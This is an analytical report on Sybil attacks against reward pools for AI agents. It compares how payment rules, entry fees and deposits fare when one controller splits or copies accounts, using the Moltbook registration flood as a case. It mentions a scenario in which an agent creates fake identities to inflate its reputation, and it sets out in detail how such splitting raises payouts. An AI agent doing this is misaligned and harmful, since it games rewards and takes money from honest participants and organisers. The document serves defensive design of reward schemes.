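# Costly and verified identity as a defence against AI agents that multiply to claim rewards

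## Why cheap copies threaten reward schemes for AI agents

An AI agent is a software system that runs a large language model in a loop, in which the model plans a step, takes it with the tools it has, checks the outcome and plans again. Such agents have started to earn and spend money. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) recounts how the infrastructure for this developed, starting with payments. The x402 protocol, which appeared in May 2025, lets a program buy data or computing over the web. Proposed standards for the Ethereum blockchain followed. ERC-8004 (August 2025) describes public registries where an agent holds an identity and builds a reputation, and ERC-8183 (February 2026) describes an escrow that holds a client's money until an evaluator judges the agent's work.

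A reward scheme is any rule that divides money, tokens or credit among registered participants. Some schemes pay a flat amount per participant. Others pay each participant for its share of a joint result, such as a dataset that many agents helped to assemble. In both cases, somebody has to decide what counts as one participant, which is hard when the participants are software.

If ten agents, each with a different owner, sign up for a $1,000 pool that the organiser splits equally among accounts, each owner receives $100. If one owner then registers a second copy of her agent under a new name, the organiser pays $90.91 to each of the eleven accounts, and she collects $181.82. Her extra $81.82 comes from the other nine owners, who lose $9.09 each, and the organiser gets no additional work. If she registers ninety-one accounts instead of two, she receives $910 and the other nine owners get $10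 each.

An *identity* is an account, key or registration that a reward scheme counts as one participant. The *controller* is the party that directs one or more identities and collects their combined earnings. After the second registration, the example has eleven identities and ten controllers. Other names for the controller include "principal" and "entity". *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026), which studies payments for training data, uses "latent provider" for the party that owns the data and "submitted identity" for the identity that the payment rule can observe.

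In a *Sybil attack*, one controller presents several identities as if they were independent participants. An owner who declares both of her accounts and asks for a single share is not committing a Sybil attack, because she does not pretend that the accounts are independent.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, treats the agent itself as the attacker. It outlines a case in which an agent discovers that it can create fake identities while looking for a way to raise its reputation score. Who had the idea makes little difference to a payment scheme, because the money still goes to one place. According to the report, fake identities can saturate any process that uses the number of agents as a signal, including payouts, reputation scores and apparent consensus.

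### Copying, registering and working

Copying an agent, registering another account and doing more useful work are separate acts, and each can happen without the others.

AI agents are routinely copied without the copies being registered anywhere. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) opens with an imagined household in 2030 whose AI assistant, told to fix a slow internet connection, spawns seventeen copies of itself to do the job. Larger swarms already exist. The article cites Kimi K2.5, a model whose maker says it can direct up to 100 sub-agents on a complex task. None of these copies needs its own account in a reward scheme. It is just as easy to register accounts without copying an agent, since a short script can fill in a sign-up form a thousand times. An owner can also get more useful work done without extra copies or accounts, by running the same agent for longer or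 giving it a better model.

Only additional useful work should earn a larger reward. An organiser funds a pool to get results, and in the ten-agent example the second account produced none. Two running instances can often do twice as much as one, but the organiser should then pay for the extra output, which the owner could submit under her existing name.

Reward schemes that pay per account do so mostly because useful work is difficult to price. Suppose an organiser asks ten agents to check a claim independently and gets back eleven matching answers. Comparing the answers will not show whether the eleventh added anything. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026), a paper on how much evidence a crowd of agents supplies, points out that identical reports can come from independent observations, while reports that look very different can be reworkings of a single one. It proves that no method using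 the reports alone can tell the two situations apart in every case. Organisers who cannot measure contributions count contributors instead, and a Sybil attack inflates that count.

### Douceur's claim

The problem predates AI agents. John Douceur of Microsoft Research described it in general terms in *The Sybil Attack* in 2002. He was writing about peer-to-peer networks, where a computer might store copies of a file on several strangers' machines so that no single failure or hostile machine could destroy it. This precaution gives no protection if one stranger is posing as all of them.

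He claims that without a trusted authority to vouch for who is who, an open system cannot in general tell one party with many identities from many parties. A computer on a network knows the others only through the messages it receives, which it groups by some persistent label, typically derived from a cryptographic key. Anyone can generate another key and so get another label. To learn whether two labels belong to two parties, the computer can ask a trusted agency, run its own check, or take the word of parties it has already accepted.

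Without an agency to certify identities, a computer must either test other parties itself or rely on identities it has already accepted to vouch for new ones. Vouching fails once an attacker holds enough accepted identities, because those can vouch for any number of invented ones. If the computer does its own check, it has to set a task that two parties could perform but one could not. This test is reliable only if everyone has nearly equal resources and takes it at the same time, which Douceur thought no large system could arrange.

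This claim is about detection among strangers in a large open system, and "cannot" means that the exceptions are too unrealistic to rely on. Douceur assumes a hostile machine without giving it a motive, and his model does not cover whether an attack benefits the attacker. A reward scheme supplies a motive, but it also creates a possibility that Douceur had no reason to consider. If a second account earned its controller nothing, the organiser would not need to detect it.

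An organisation can act as an identity authority even if it doesn't issue identity documents. Douceur gave the example of a storage system that labelled each machine partly by its internet address. The system's security depended implicitly on the organisation that allocates addresses, and he warned that a proposed privacy feature in the next version of the internet protocol would weaken that security. Designers should know when their systems rely on such an authority, because an apparently unrelated change elsewhere can remove the protection it provides.

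### What is different about AI agents

The epigraph to Douceur's paper, from Judith Donath, a writer on online identity, suggests that a person can have as many electronic personas as they have "time and energy" for. This is a real limit for humans, because keeping up twenty convincing characters on a forum would be a full-time job.

The limit more or less disappears with AI agents. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a proposal for knowledge bases that agents write and review together, puts the marginal cost of a new agent identity near zero and notes that an attacker can use a program to start thousands. Gatta and colleagues add that software can also operate and coordinate the identities, so the fakes can rate, answer and vouch for one another without human involvement.

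Copying an agent's files and settings costs almost nothing, as does opening an extra account on a site that does not charge, but a copy that does a full day's work uses about as much computing as the original would. That expense gives reward schemes only limited protection, because an extra account may not need to do much work. The second account in the $1,000 pool never has to work at all, and when a scheme requires some activity from each account, that activity often costs very little.

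*Deliberative Curation* uses a stricter version of that demand. A new account starts with minimal weight and gains more by waiting and by making contributions that pass review. The effort needed to build up real standing therefore rises in proportion to the number of accounts. However, enough minimal-weight accounts can together outweigh an established member, and *Deliberative Curation* concedes that the waiting period is a weak barrier against a patient attacker.

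Then there is nothing physical to count. Checks on human identity rest in the end on the fact that each person has one body. AI systems have none, and as Arbel and colleagues put it, they can copy, split, merge, swarm and vanish. Counting machines is no substitute, because even one conversation with a language model can move between chips in different parts of the world. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Web 4.0*, a survey of AI agents on blockchains, list this among the field's open problems: an agent's capabilities can be duplicated at almost no cost, no biological substrate anchors its uniqueness, and no current standard guarantees that two registered agents are distinct. Lifespans are a further nuisance. Some agents persist, while others come and go within seconds, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) points out, so an accurate census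 could be out of date before the organiser sends the first payment. (Philosophers and lawyers also disagree about what would make two AI agents two in the first place.)

The third difference, and the most awkward for designing a defence, is that honest people have good reasons to run many instances. A ban on duplicates would outlaw the seventeen-copy repair job along with the attack. Many registrations under one owner don't prove an attack either. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), an empirical study of the ERC-8004 registries, found that on Ethereum 446 batch transactions, 2.6% of all registration transactions, accounted for 15,607 of 32,343 registered agents. The top 1% of wallets there owned 58.5% of the agents. The study traced part of this concentration to platforms that register agents and pass them on to others, or that link existing services to the registry, without operating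 every agent themselves, so a marketplace can leave the same pattern as an attacker.

### Moltbook in early 2026

The best-known case of accounts far outnumbering the people behind them is Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents modelled on Reddit, which launched on 27 January 2026. Four days later, researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, told the site's maintainer that its database was open to anyone. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports about 1.5 million registered agents and about 17,000 human owners, or 88 agents per owner. Anyone could register millions of agents with a simple loop because the site did not limit the rate of sign-ups. The site also could not check whether an "agent" was an AI.

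The average of 88 accounts per owner is a poor guide to what a typical owner did. According to eWeek's *Inside Moltbook*, Gal Nagli, who worked on the Wiz disclosure, had posted that he registered 500,000 accounts with a single agent. Fortune (2026) later reported the number as 1 million. Removing 500,000 accounts from the 1.5 million total leaves about 59 per owner, and removing 1 million leaves about 29, though it is unclear how many of his registrations were in the database when Wiz counted. The uneven distribution matters more here than the average, because if someone had divided a pool equally among the 1.5 million accounts, one researcher with 500,000 of them would have received a third of the money.

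The figure of 17,000 is also less reliable than it looks. Moltbook tied agents to owners through accounts on X, the social network, and *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) examined 18,651 of these accounts. It found that 5,765 of them, or 30.9%, had no followers, which suggests throwaway accounts, and that another 6.7% had handles in a pattern typical of automated sign-up. Some of the accounts with no followers surely belong to real people who seldom use X. Still, if an organiser had responded to the flood by paying once per owner, attackers would have switched from multiplying Moltbook accounts to multiplying X accounts.

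Activity on the site also shows a gap between registering and working. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) collected Moltbook data for 61 days, up to 29 March, and found 175,036 distinct agents. Registrations had passed eight times that number in the site's first week. The site capped how many comments the collection scripts could retrieve, so the true number of active agents may well be higher. The data did not show which of the agents ran autonomously and which were controlled by humans.

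Reid and colleagues cite the Moltbook numbers as some evidence of identity fabrication, which seems about right. The numbers are limited evidence about reward schemes, because one owner can run many agents without fabricating identities, and because Moltbook accounts earned karma, a reputation score, while the pool in the example pays cash. Moltbook does show that an account on a site with no defences cost roughly nothing, and that people ran up the numbers even without a $1,000 pool to claim.

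### Two families of defence

Burnat and Davidson reduce Douceur's result to two remedies, a scarce resource or a trusted authority, and the defences fall into the same two groups. *Costly identity* makes each account use up or tie up something scarce, such as an entry fee, a deposit or computing power. The organiser relies on an extra account costing more than it brings in, which is $81.82 for the second account in the ten-agent pool, and does not ask who is behind it. *Verified identity* relies on an issuer, which might certify that a human who has not already enrolled is behind the account, or that a particular developer, operator or device is. The organiser can then refuse duplicates or pay them as one account.

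## What a second identity earns under different payment rules

An organiser who splits a pool equally per account gives every controller a reason to open more accounts. The organiser could instead pay each account for its contribution to the joint result, so that an account that adds nothing should earn nothing. However, the best-known way of calculating these payments can be exploited with just two accounts.

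That method is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. If participants join a project one at a time, each raises its value by some amount, called the participant's marginal contribution, which depends on who has already joined. A participant's Shapley value is its marginal contribution averaged over every order in which the participants could join. The payments add up to the value of the joint result. Participants that make the same difference receive the same amount, and one that never makes a difference receives nothing.

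### Splitting work when every part is needed

Burnat and Davidson give an example with two data owners, A and B. A buyer values their combined data at 1 and either dataset alone at nothing, as might happen if A held the English half of a set of translations and B the French half. Whoever joins second completes the set and gets credit for the whole value. Each owner joins second in one of the two possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2.

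A then registers two accounts and splits its data between them, so the buyer now needs all three accounts. The three accounts can join in six orders. The last to join gets the full credit, and each account is last in two of the six orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. A collects 2/3 for the same data that used to earn it 1/2, and B's payment drops to 1/3.

The *split gain* is the change in a controller's total reward, before identity costs, when it replaces one identity with several. It is 1/6 in this example. For a larger project, suppose there are n controllers with one account each and that the project is worthless unless everyone takes part. Each controller earns 1/n of the value. If one of them replaces its account with k accounts, all of them essential, there are n + k − 1 accounts with equal claims, and this controller collects k/(n + k − 1). Dividing by the original 1/n shows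 how many times larger its payment has become:

nk/(n + k − 1)

This is greater than 1 whenever n and k are both at least 2.

Equal payment per account produces the same formula. In the $1,000 pool with ten agents, the second account multiplied its owner's income by 20/11, which is the formula with n = 10 and k = 2. When every account is essential, the Shapley value also divides the money equally, because the accounts are interchangeable.

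With many other participants, k accounts earn almost k times as much as one, but each further account adds less than the one before. In the $1,000 pool, a tenth account would add $26.32, less than a third of what the second added. Any fixed charge per account would therefore make adding another account unprofitable at some point.

Most joint work can partly succeed without any one contributor, which makes the gain from splitting smaller under Shapley payments. Burnat and Davidson simulated a market in which eight providers supplied 60 examples each to train a classifier. When one provider spread its data over three accounts, equal pay per account multiplied its income by 2.40, as the formula predicts. Shapley payments multiplied it by 1.60, which is still a strong incentive to open two extra accounts. With two accounts the Shapley figure was 1.37, against 1.78 from the formula, and with four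 it was 1.78, against 2.91. The Shapley gains were smaller probably because the classifier worked reasonably well without any one provider's data, whereas the formula assumes that it would fail completely.

### Why exact Shapley payments cannot resist splitting

Burnat and Davidson turn their two-owner example into an impossibility theorem. It concerns projects whose value never falls when somebody joins. For such projects, no payment rule can have both of these properties:

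1. Every reported account receives exactly its Shapley value, computed over the reported accounts.
2. No controller can raise its total payment by replacing one account with several.

A rule with the second property is *false-name-proof*. The proof of the theorem starts with any rule that has the first property. Such a rule must pay 1/2 to A when A and B each report one account. If A splits into two accounts, the rule must pay 1/3 to each of the three accounts, so A receives 2/3. A gains by splitting, so the rule is not false-name-proof. The conflict exists even in very simple cases, since the projects in this argument are worth either 0 or 1.

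The first property leaves only the Shapley value to consider, so the result is more a fact about that rule than a general impossibility. But the example supports a broader conclusion, because the proof uses only the fact that the Shapley value pays out the full value and treats interchangeable accounts alike. Any other rule with those two features would also have to pay each owner 1/2 before the split and each account 1/3 after it, so changing how the rule averages contributions won't remove the gain from splitting. The organiser has to hold back some of the money, treat seemingly interchangeable accounts differently, or find out something more than what each group of accounts can achieve together, such as who owns them.

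The theorem does not imply that every split increases the splitter's share. Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues (2014) studied projects that succeed once the participants' combined weight reaches a quota, in *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games*. The weights could be votes, or amounts of computing power that a task requires. In their examples, three participants have a weight of 2 each, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3, and one of them splits into two accounts with a weight of 1 each. If the quota is 6, every account is needed and the splitter's combined share rises to 1/2. If the quota is 4, it stays at 1/3. If the quota is 5, it falls to 1/6, because the project now needs only one of the two small accounts and either can replace the other.

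For this class of projects, Aziz and colleagues prove that splitting in two can at most double a participant's payment, but a badly chosen split can lose it far more than half. They also prove that deciding whether a profitable split exists is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. This is weak protection because fast methods exist when the weights are not enormous numbers, and an attacker needs to find only one split that works.

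The Shapley value does resist a different manipulation that is easy to confuse with a Sybil attack. *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* (Basteck and Huettner, 2023) considers a group of existing participants that misreports which of its members achieved what. In the paper's example, the managers of a firm's search and email advertising credit email with some sales that the two had produced jointly. The managers' combined Shapley payment stays the same as long as the misreport doesn't change the contributions of anyone outside the group. A controller that already has several accounts therefore gains nothing by moving credit among them in this way. The result doesn't cover Sybil attacks, because it assumes a fixed list of participants and a Sybil attack adds new ones.

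### Copying work that is already there

Splitting requires work that can be cut into parts. With software, it is often easier to submit the same work twice, and payments based on the Shapley value also reward this duplication in a large class of projects.

*Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) studies submodular projects, which have diminishing returns: a participant adds no more to a large group than to a smaller group within it. Pooled training data often behaves this way, since the tenth dataset tends to overlap with the previous nine. The paper assumes that a copy adds nothing to a group that already contains the original or another copy. Even so, it proves that a controller's total Shapley payment rises or stays level with each further copy, and approaches the value that the controller's work would have had if nobody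 else had taken part.

One of their examples shows why. In a project with three participants, one of them adds 3 if it joins first, 2 on average if it joins second and 1 if it joins last. Each position is equally likely, so its Shapley value is 2. If it registers one copy, only the first of its two accounts to arrive earns anything. The participant's chance of arriving before both others rises from 1/3 to 1/2, and its chance of arriving after both falls from 1/3 to 1/6, so its total payment rises to 7/3. With enough copies, one of them would almost always arrive before everybody else, and the total would approach 3.

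This result depends on diminishing returns. If A and B are both needed, as in the translation example, adding a copy of A's complete dataset lowers A's total from 1/2 to 1/3. B's Shapley value rises because B is now the only participant without a substitute. A controller therefore does better to split its work into pieces if the work is indispensable, and to copy it if the work is replaceable. An organiser who blocks one of these tactics still has to deal with the other.

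Burnat and Davidson found a similar effect in simulations. In the market with eight providers, spreading duplicated examples over extra accounts multiplied the attacker's Shapley payment by 1.74, and slightly altered duplicates raised it just as much. In smaller tests with four providers, the effect varied widely with the material. Altered duplicates of news texts multiplied the payment by 1.72, but those of photographs by only 1.07.

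### Shapley credit for language-model agents

Some researchers have proposed using the Shapley value to share rewards among AI agents, usually without considering that the agents might multiply. In *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025) propose dividing a team's score among the language-model agents that earned it and training each agent on its share. To value a subset of the team, they would rerun the task with only those agents active and replace each of the others with a fixed stand-in, which might do nothing. They argue that this discourages rivalry because duplicating another agent's work "yields near-zero marginal credit".

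Under the Shapley value, an owner can earn more by adding copies of her agent. Suppose either of two agents can do the whole task alone, for a score of 1. Whichever joins first gets all the credit, and each is first in half of the possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. If the owner of one agent adds a copy, each of the three agents is first in a third of the orders, and she collects 2/3. With ten accounts against one, she would collect 10/11. An agent can also earn more by copying a rival. If one agent can do the task and another can do nothing, the first earns 1 and the second 0, but once the second has copied the first, they earn 1/2 each.

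The claim would hold if the copy always joined after the original, since it would then never add anything, but Shapley's average also includes the orders in which the copy joins first. To discourage redundant messages, Yang and colleagues also have a judge label each message, and the system divides an agent's credit among its messages according to those labels. This doesn't change the agent's total, so a redundant agent keeps its share.

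The paper's proposal is for training a team whose members the developer has chosen, where nobody is registering fake agents to make money. The paper is also conceptual and reports no experiments. The mistake would become expensive if an open marketplace used the scheme to pay strangers.

*Shapley-Coop* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to such a marketplace because its agents are self-interested and negotiate payments with one another. In the simplest test, one agent must pull a lever at a cost of 1 so that another can go through a door and collect 10. Neither can gain alone. The Shapley value splits the net gain of 9 equally, so the agent at the door pays the other 5.5 and each ends up with 4.5. The method helped agents cooperate in this test, in a multi-step battle game and in a simulated software company, but the set of agents was fixed each time. If the agent at the lever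 could present the pull as a job for two agents, both essential, the 9 would be split equally among three accounts. It would hold two of them and end up with 6 instead of 4.5.

The formula that Hua and colleagues give for settling accounts after a task is also flawed, because it equals the Shapley value only in special cases. It multiplies a single number, the loss to the whole group if the agent had been absent, by weights that sum to 1, so the result is that same number. In the lever test, it would entitle each agent to the full 9, and the agents would then have to bargain down to payments that the total reward could cover.

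### Leave-one-out and Banzhaf payments

The *leave-one-out* rule pays each account the loss that its absence would cause. It takes little computation, because the organiser evaluates the full group and then removes one account at a time. If an account has an exact duplicate, both earn nothing, because removing either one makes no difference.

Another alternative is the Banzhaf value, which comes from the study of voting power. It averages an account's marginal contribution over every possible group of the other accounts, counting each group equally, whereas the Shapley value gives equal weight to each group size. The table shows A's total payment under each rule when A uses one, two or three accounts, for two projects that A and B carry out together, each worth 1.

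| Payment rule | A and B both needed, A splits its work | A or B sufficient, A copies its work |
|---|---|---|
| Equal pay per account | 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 | 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 |
| Shapley | 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 | 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 |
| Leave-one-out | 1, 2, 3 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Raw Banzhaf | 1/2, 1/2, 3/8 | 1/2, 1/2, 3/8 |

Of these rules, leave-one-out protects least against splitting. Every essential account can claim the full value, so A's claim grows in proportion to the number of accounts it holds, and the total soon exceeds what the project is worth. The rule also pays nothing for duplicated work, which an attacker can use against others. If A is the only one able to do a job, it earns 1, but it earns nothing once somebody else registers a copy of its work.

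Banzhaf payments resist extra accounts much better. In both projects, a controller with k accounts receives k/2^(k−1) times its original payment, which is 1 for two accounts, 3/4 for three and 1/2 for four. Han and colleagues prove that under diminishing returns one extra copy leaves the controller's total unchanged, and that many copies drive it towards zero. In Burnat and Davidson's simulated market, an attacker with three accounts earned 0.93 times its honest payment by splitting and 0.70 times by duplicating.

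The rule achieves this by leaving part of the project's value unpaid. If four participants are all essential, each has a Banzhaf value of 1/8, so the organiser pays out only half of the value. With ten essential participants, the organiser pays out about 2%. If the organiser scaled the payments up to distribute the full value, interchangeable accounts would share it equally and the gain from splitting would return. The table therefore specifies "raw" values. Aziz and colleagues use the scaled version, and in their example with a quota of 6, splitting raises the Banzhaf share from 1/3 to 1/2, just as it raises the Shapley share. Han and colleagues construct a modified Shapley value that resists copying, but it may also leave part of the value undistributed.

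Raw Banzhaf payments are open to sabotage as well. When A opens a second account in either project in the table, its own total stays at 1/2, but B's payment falls from 1/2 to 1/4. A competitor could therefore drive B out of the market without losing any revenue.

A rule that penalises splitting may reward merging. In the project with four essential participants, three of them earn 3/8 between them under raw Banzhaf. If they merge into a single account, the project has two participants and the merged account earns 1/2, a third more for the same work. The three get this gain as soon as two of them merge. Those two still earn 1/4 between them, but the third participant's payment rises from 1/8 to 1/4 because there are now fewer accounts. The fourth participant gains the most, going from 1/8 to 1/2 once the other three have merged.

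Merging accounts can also increase earnings under the Shapley value. In the voting example with a quota of 5, the two small accounts earn 1/6 together but would earn 1/3 as one. A participant who buys out another compares the new payment only with its own earlier payment. Aziz and colleagues report that absorbing another participant's weight never reduces the buyer's payment under the Shapley value but can under the Banzhaf rule. An earlier paper, *False name manipulations in weighted voting games* (2009), treats this as an advantage of the Shapley value. An organiser paying for independent checks might disagree, since each merger or takeover leaves one fewer checker.

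### Payment in proportion to work

Paying miners in proportion to their guesses rewards neither splitting nor merging. Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2019), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards*, analyse how Bitcoin pays its miners, the computers that compete to add the next block of transactions by guessing the solution to a puzzle. Each guess is equally likely to succeed, so if miner i makes h_i guesses per second, its expected share of the reward is h_i divided by the total guesses per second of all miners.

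Splitting into several accounts gains a miner nothing when expected rewards are proportional to computing power. A miner with 30 of 100 units of computing power expects 30% of the reward. If it divides the power between two accounts with 10 and 20 units, it expects 10% from one and 20% from the other. The total is the same for any division or merger.

Departing from the proportional rule can reward miners for merging or splitting. Chen and colleagues compare it with one rule that pays according to the square of each miner's power and another that uses the square root. For illustration, suppose three miners have 1 unit each. Under the square rule each gets 1/3 of the reward, but two of them can merge and collect 4/5 instead of 2/3. Under the square-root rule, a miner with 4 units facing one equal rival gets 1/2, and can raise this to 2/3 by opening four accounts with 1 unit each. Organisers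 might be tempted to pay small contributors a little extra per unit because it seems generous, but this encourages splitting. They might also be tempted to give large contributors a bonus because it seems efficient, but this encourages merging.

Chen and colleagues prove that the proportional rule is the only one that never charges miners, always pays out the whole reward, ignores miners' names, and gives them no reason to split or merge. The proof assumes that miners care only about their average reward, but real miners also dislike uncertainty. In a lottery with one winner per block, a small miner might expect to wait years for its first payment, so miners form pools to share their winnings. If miners are averse to risk, no lottery that pays anything can treat accounts alike, stay within its budget, and remove the incentives both to split and to merge. Dividing each reward into exact shares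 keeps all the good properties of the proportional rule, so organisers of agent markets should pay each participant a share instead of drawing a winner.

The proportional rule also pays out all the money and treats equal accounts alike, but this doesn't contradict the conclusion drawn from the translation example, because the rule uses extra information. The Shapley value is calculated from what each group of accounts can achieve, whereas the proportional rule requires a number for each account, and accounts with different numbers are not interchangeable. When a miner splits in two, each of its accounts has a smaller number than the original.

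Computing power is a suitable measure on which to base payments. Chen and colleagues describe how a blockchain could estimate it by collecting many solutions to a puzzle of medium difficulty instead of waiting for one solution to a hard puzzle. More solutions from an account indicate more computing power. The estimate does not require the miner to be honest or identified, and a miner who splits its computing power equally between two accounts produces about as many solutions in total as it would with one.

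Much of what AI agents do cannot be measured like this, because the measure has to be additive. The parts of a controller's work must together count for exactly as much as the whole. Half of the English sentences in the translation example are worth nothing on their own, and there is no obvious number to assign to them. Counting sentences would be additive, but A's share would then depend on how many sentences it supplied rather than on how much the buyer needed them. Paying by computing time would also be additive, but it would reward agents for being slow.

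Copying must also not inflate the measure. A miner who copies its software to a second account gets no extra guesses per second, because the machine is no faster. Copying data, however, can increase the number of examples submitted. Burnat and Davidson tested a rule that paid the same amount for every submitted example, which is proportional payment with examples as the unit. Splitting a dataset over three accounts left the provider's income unchanged, but submitting duplicated examples through extra accounts multiplied it by 1.77, slightly more than under the Shapley value. An organiser who pays per example therefore has to recognise the copies before counting.

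## Entry fees and refundable deposits

If the payment rule rewards an agent for splitting into several accounts, an organiser can charge a fee for each account. But if every account is paid equally, a fee high enough to make a second account unprofitable also takes nearly everything an honest participant earns.

### The break-even fee

Suppose n owners with one account each share a pool of V, so that each receives V/n. If one of them opens a second account, the organiser divides the pool by n + 1 and she collects 2V/(n + 1). The fee that cancels her gain is the difference:

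2V/(n + 1) − V/n = V(n − 1)/(n(n + 1))

The fee divided by the honest reward of V/n is (n − 1)/(n + 1). With ten agents and V = $1,000, the fee is 9/11 of $100, or $81.82. The table shows the same calculation for other numbers of owners.

| Honest owners | Reward per account | Break-even fee | Left after the fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $500.00 | $166.67 | $333.33 |
| 10 | $100.00 | $81.82 | $18.18 |
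| 100 | $10.00 | $9.80 | $0.20 |
| 1,000 | $1.00 | $0.998 | $0.002 |

The fee needed to deter a second account approaches an account's whole reward as the number of owners grows. A second account is paid as much as any other, and the owner loses only the amount by which it reduces her first account's payment. With ten owners, the second account receives $90.91 and the first loses $9.09. With a thousand owners, the first loses a tenth of a cent, because the other 999 owners bear almost all of the reduction. A flat fee high enough to make the second account unprofitable would therefore also take almost all of the first account's payment.

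Honest owners pay the fee too. At $81.82 each, the ten owners pay back $818 of the $1,000 pool, and anyone whose agent costs more than $18.18 to run would lose money by entering.

A lower fee may leave owners worse off. Burnat and Davidson calculate that an owner with k accounts gains (n − 1)/((n + k − 1)(n + k)) of the pool by opening one more. This gain is largest for the first extra account, so a fee that deters the second account deters all the others, while a smaller fee only limits how many an attacker opens. With a $20 fee in the ten-agent pool, for example, a single attacker would open twelve accounts, paying $240 in fees to collect $571. If all ten owners respond in the same way, they settle at 45 accounts in total, with four or five each. Together they pay $900 in fees, and each keeps about $10, less than the $18 that the higher fee would have left them.

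The fee or deposit has to be charged for each account. *One Node, Two Roles* (2026), a study of operators who run nodes for blockchain networks, separates the cost of entry from the cost of each identity and examines the conditions under which every operator runs only one identity. The entry cost may keep some operators out, but those who have paid it do not incur it again for a second identity. The effort of building a good agent therefore does not protect an organiser against duplicate accounts, because the owner has already made that effort for the first one.

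A better payment rule lets the organiser charge a lower fee. In Burnat and Davidson's simulated market, cancelling the gain from splitting in two would have taken a fee of 78% of the honest reward under equal pay, but only 37% under Shapley payments. An organiser who pays in proportion to work needs no fee to deter splitting.

### Burning, recycling or returning the money

What the organiser does with the fees matters as much as their size. The attacker loses the money if the organiser burns it or gives it to charity. If the organiser instead adds it to the pool, which the accounts share equally, the fee has no effect, because each account pays $81.82 and gets $81.82 back. An owner with two accounts pays twice and gets both payments back.

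Recycling can work if a new account has no share in its own fee. Suppose the organiser divides the eleventh account's fee among the ten existing accounts. The attacker owns one of those, so she gets a tenth of the fee back, and the organiser has to raise the fee from $81.82 to $90.91 to compensate, which equals what the new account earns from the pool. Each of the other nine owners then gets back the $9.09 that the new account cost them.

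A *deposit* is money that an owner locks up to obtain an identity and gets back unless she forfeits it. If she gets it back, she has lost only what the money could have earned in the meantime. At 5% a year, one month's interest is about 0.42%, so a deposit held for a month must be about $19,600 to cost her $81.82. The ten honest owners would together have to lock up $196,000 to share $1,000. Holding deposits for a year would reduce the amount required to about $1,640 per account, which is still about sixteen times each owner's $100 share.

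Calculations of whether an attack is profitable can easily overlook the refund. *Trustless Federated Learning at Edge-Scale* (2025), a design for training one model across many people's devices, pays a base reward to each identity and requires a deposit at least as large. Its proof that fake identities lose money subtracts the whole deposit, as if the attacker had spent it. If she gets it back after a month, a $10 deposit against a $10 base reward costs her about four cents in lost interest. The defence then depends almost entirely on the other cost in the proof, the cost of attestation (a signed statement about the device or software behind each identity).

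### Forfeiture and rising fees

The threat of forfeiture makes a deposit a stronger deterrent, but only against conduct that somebody can detect. *MAGNET* (2026), a proposal for a decentralised network that trains specialised models, gives the usual condition that cheating is unprofitable if the seized part of the deposit plus the cheat's lost future rewards exceeds the one-time gain. The proposal adds that k identities need k deposits and concludes that Sybil attacks are unattractive, but one of its stated assumptions is that misbehaviour is correctly identified.

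That assumption is reasonable for some offences, such as fabricating a result, which a network can catch by redoing the work. But a duplicate account may return good work. Its only offence is sharing an owner with another account, which rechecking the work can't reveal. If the organiser catches one duplicate in ten and keeps its deposit, the deposit has to be about $818 to deter a second account, ignoring interest and any reward that the organiser also withholds. If the organiser catches one in a hundred, the deposit has to be about $8,200. If the organiser catches none, only the lost interest on the deposit deters anyone.

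Forfeiture works better against large operations if catching one account exposes the others. *NFT-Based Reward Mechanisms* (2026) assumes this in its model of a "farmer" who chooses how many accounts to run, on the grounds that organisers can link accounts through device information, funding paths or correlated behaviour. If, for example, the organiser has a 5% chance of catching any given account, a farmer with twenty accounts has a 64% chance of losing all twenty deposits, while one with two accounts has a 10% chance of losing both and may well accept that risk.

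To spare honest entrants, an organiser could make each person's first account free and charge more for each further one, but only if it can tell which accounts belong to the same person. An attacker will present every account as her first. Shared devices or payment histories may reveal the connection, but an organiser who trusts that evidence could refuse the second account instead of charging more for it. Without such evidence, the fee can only rise with the total number of registrations, so honest people who register late pay more because of the attacker's accounts.

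### Dues for newcomers

Earlier internet communities also faced a trade-off between charging newcomers and distrusting them. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied people who misbehave, drop their name and return under another. This differs from holding several names at once, but both depend on new names costing little.

In their model, players meet in random pairs. Each earns 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater earns 2 and the other loses 1. After each round, some players leave and newcomers replace them. If names are permanent, everyone can punish a player who cheated in the previous round, which is enough to keep players cooperating. If players can get new names for free, a cheater can return as a newcomer and escape punishment.

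Cooperation can survive if established players sometimes cheat newcomers, who are expected to cooperate anyway. This treatment is the newcomer's dues, and a cheat who changes her name has to go through it again. It lowers the average payoff from 1 to 1 − α/(2 − α), where α is the fraction of players who leave in each round. If a tenth of them leave, the average is about 0.95. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does substantially better in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, so a community cannot avoid treating innocent newcomers badly as long as names are free.

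An entry fee lets others treat newcomers well from the start instead of distrusting them, but it may exclude people. Friedman and Resnick give an example in which wealthy players value money at a hundredth of what poor players do. Cheating once gains a player 1, so a fee would have to be at least 100 to deter the wealthy. A poor player, who expects to stay for ten rounds worth 1 each, would never pay that. The problem is worse with deposits, since a hobbyist with one agent is much less likely than a company to have $19,600 to spare for a month.

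They also considered sharing each round's fees among the players from the previous round. A player who stayed for an average length of time would get her money back, but those who left early would lose money, and others would stay just to collect the payments. This last problem would be worse with software, because an idle agent costs very little to keep registered. A probation period is a weak deterrent for the same reason.

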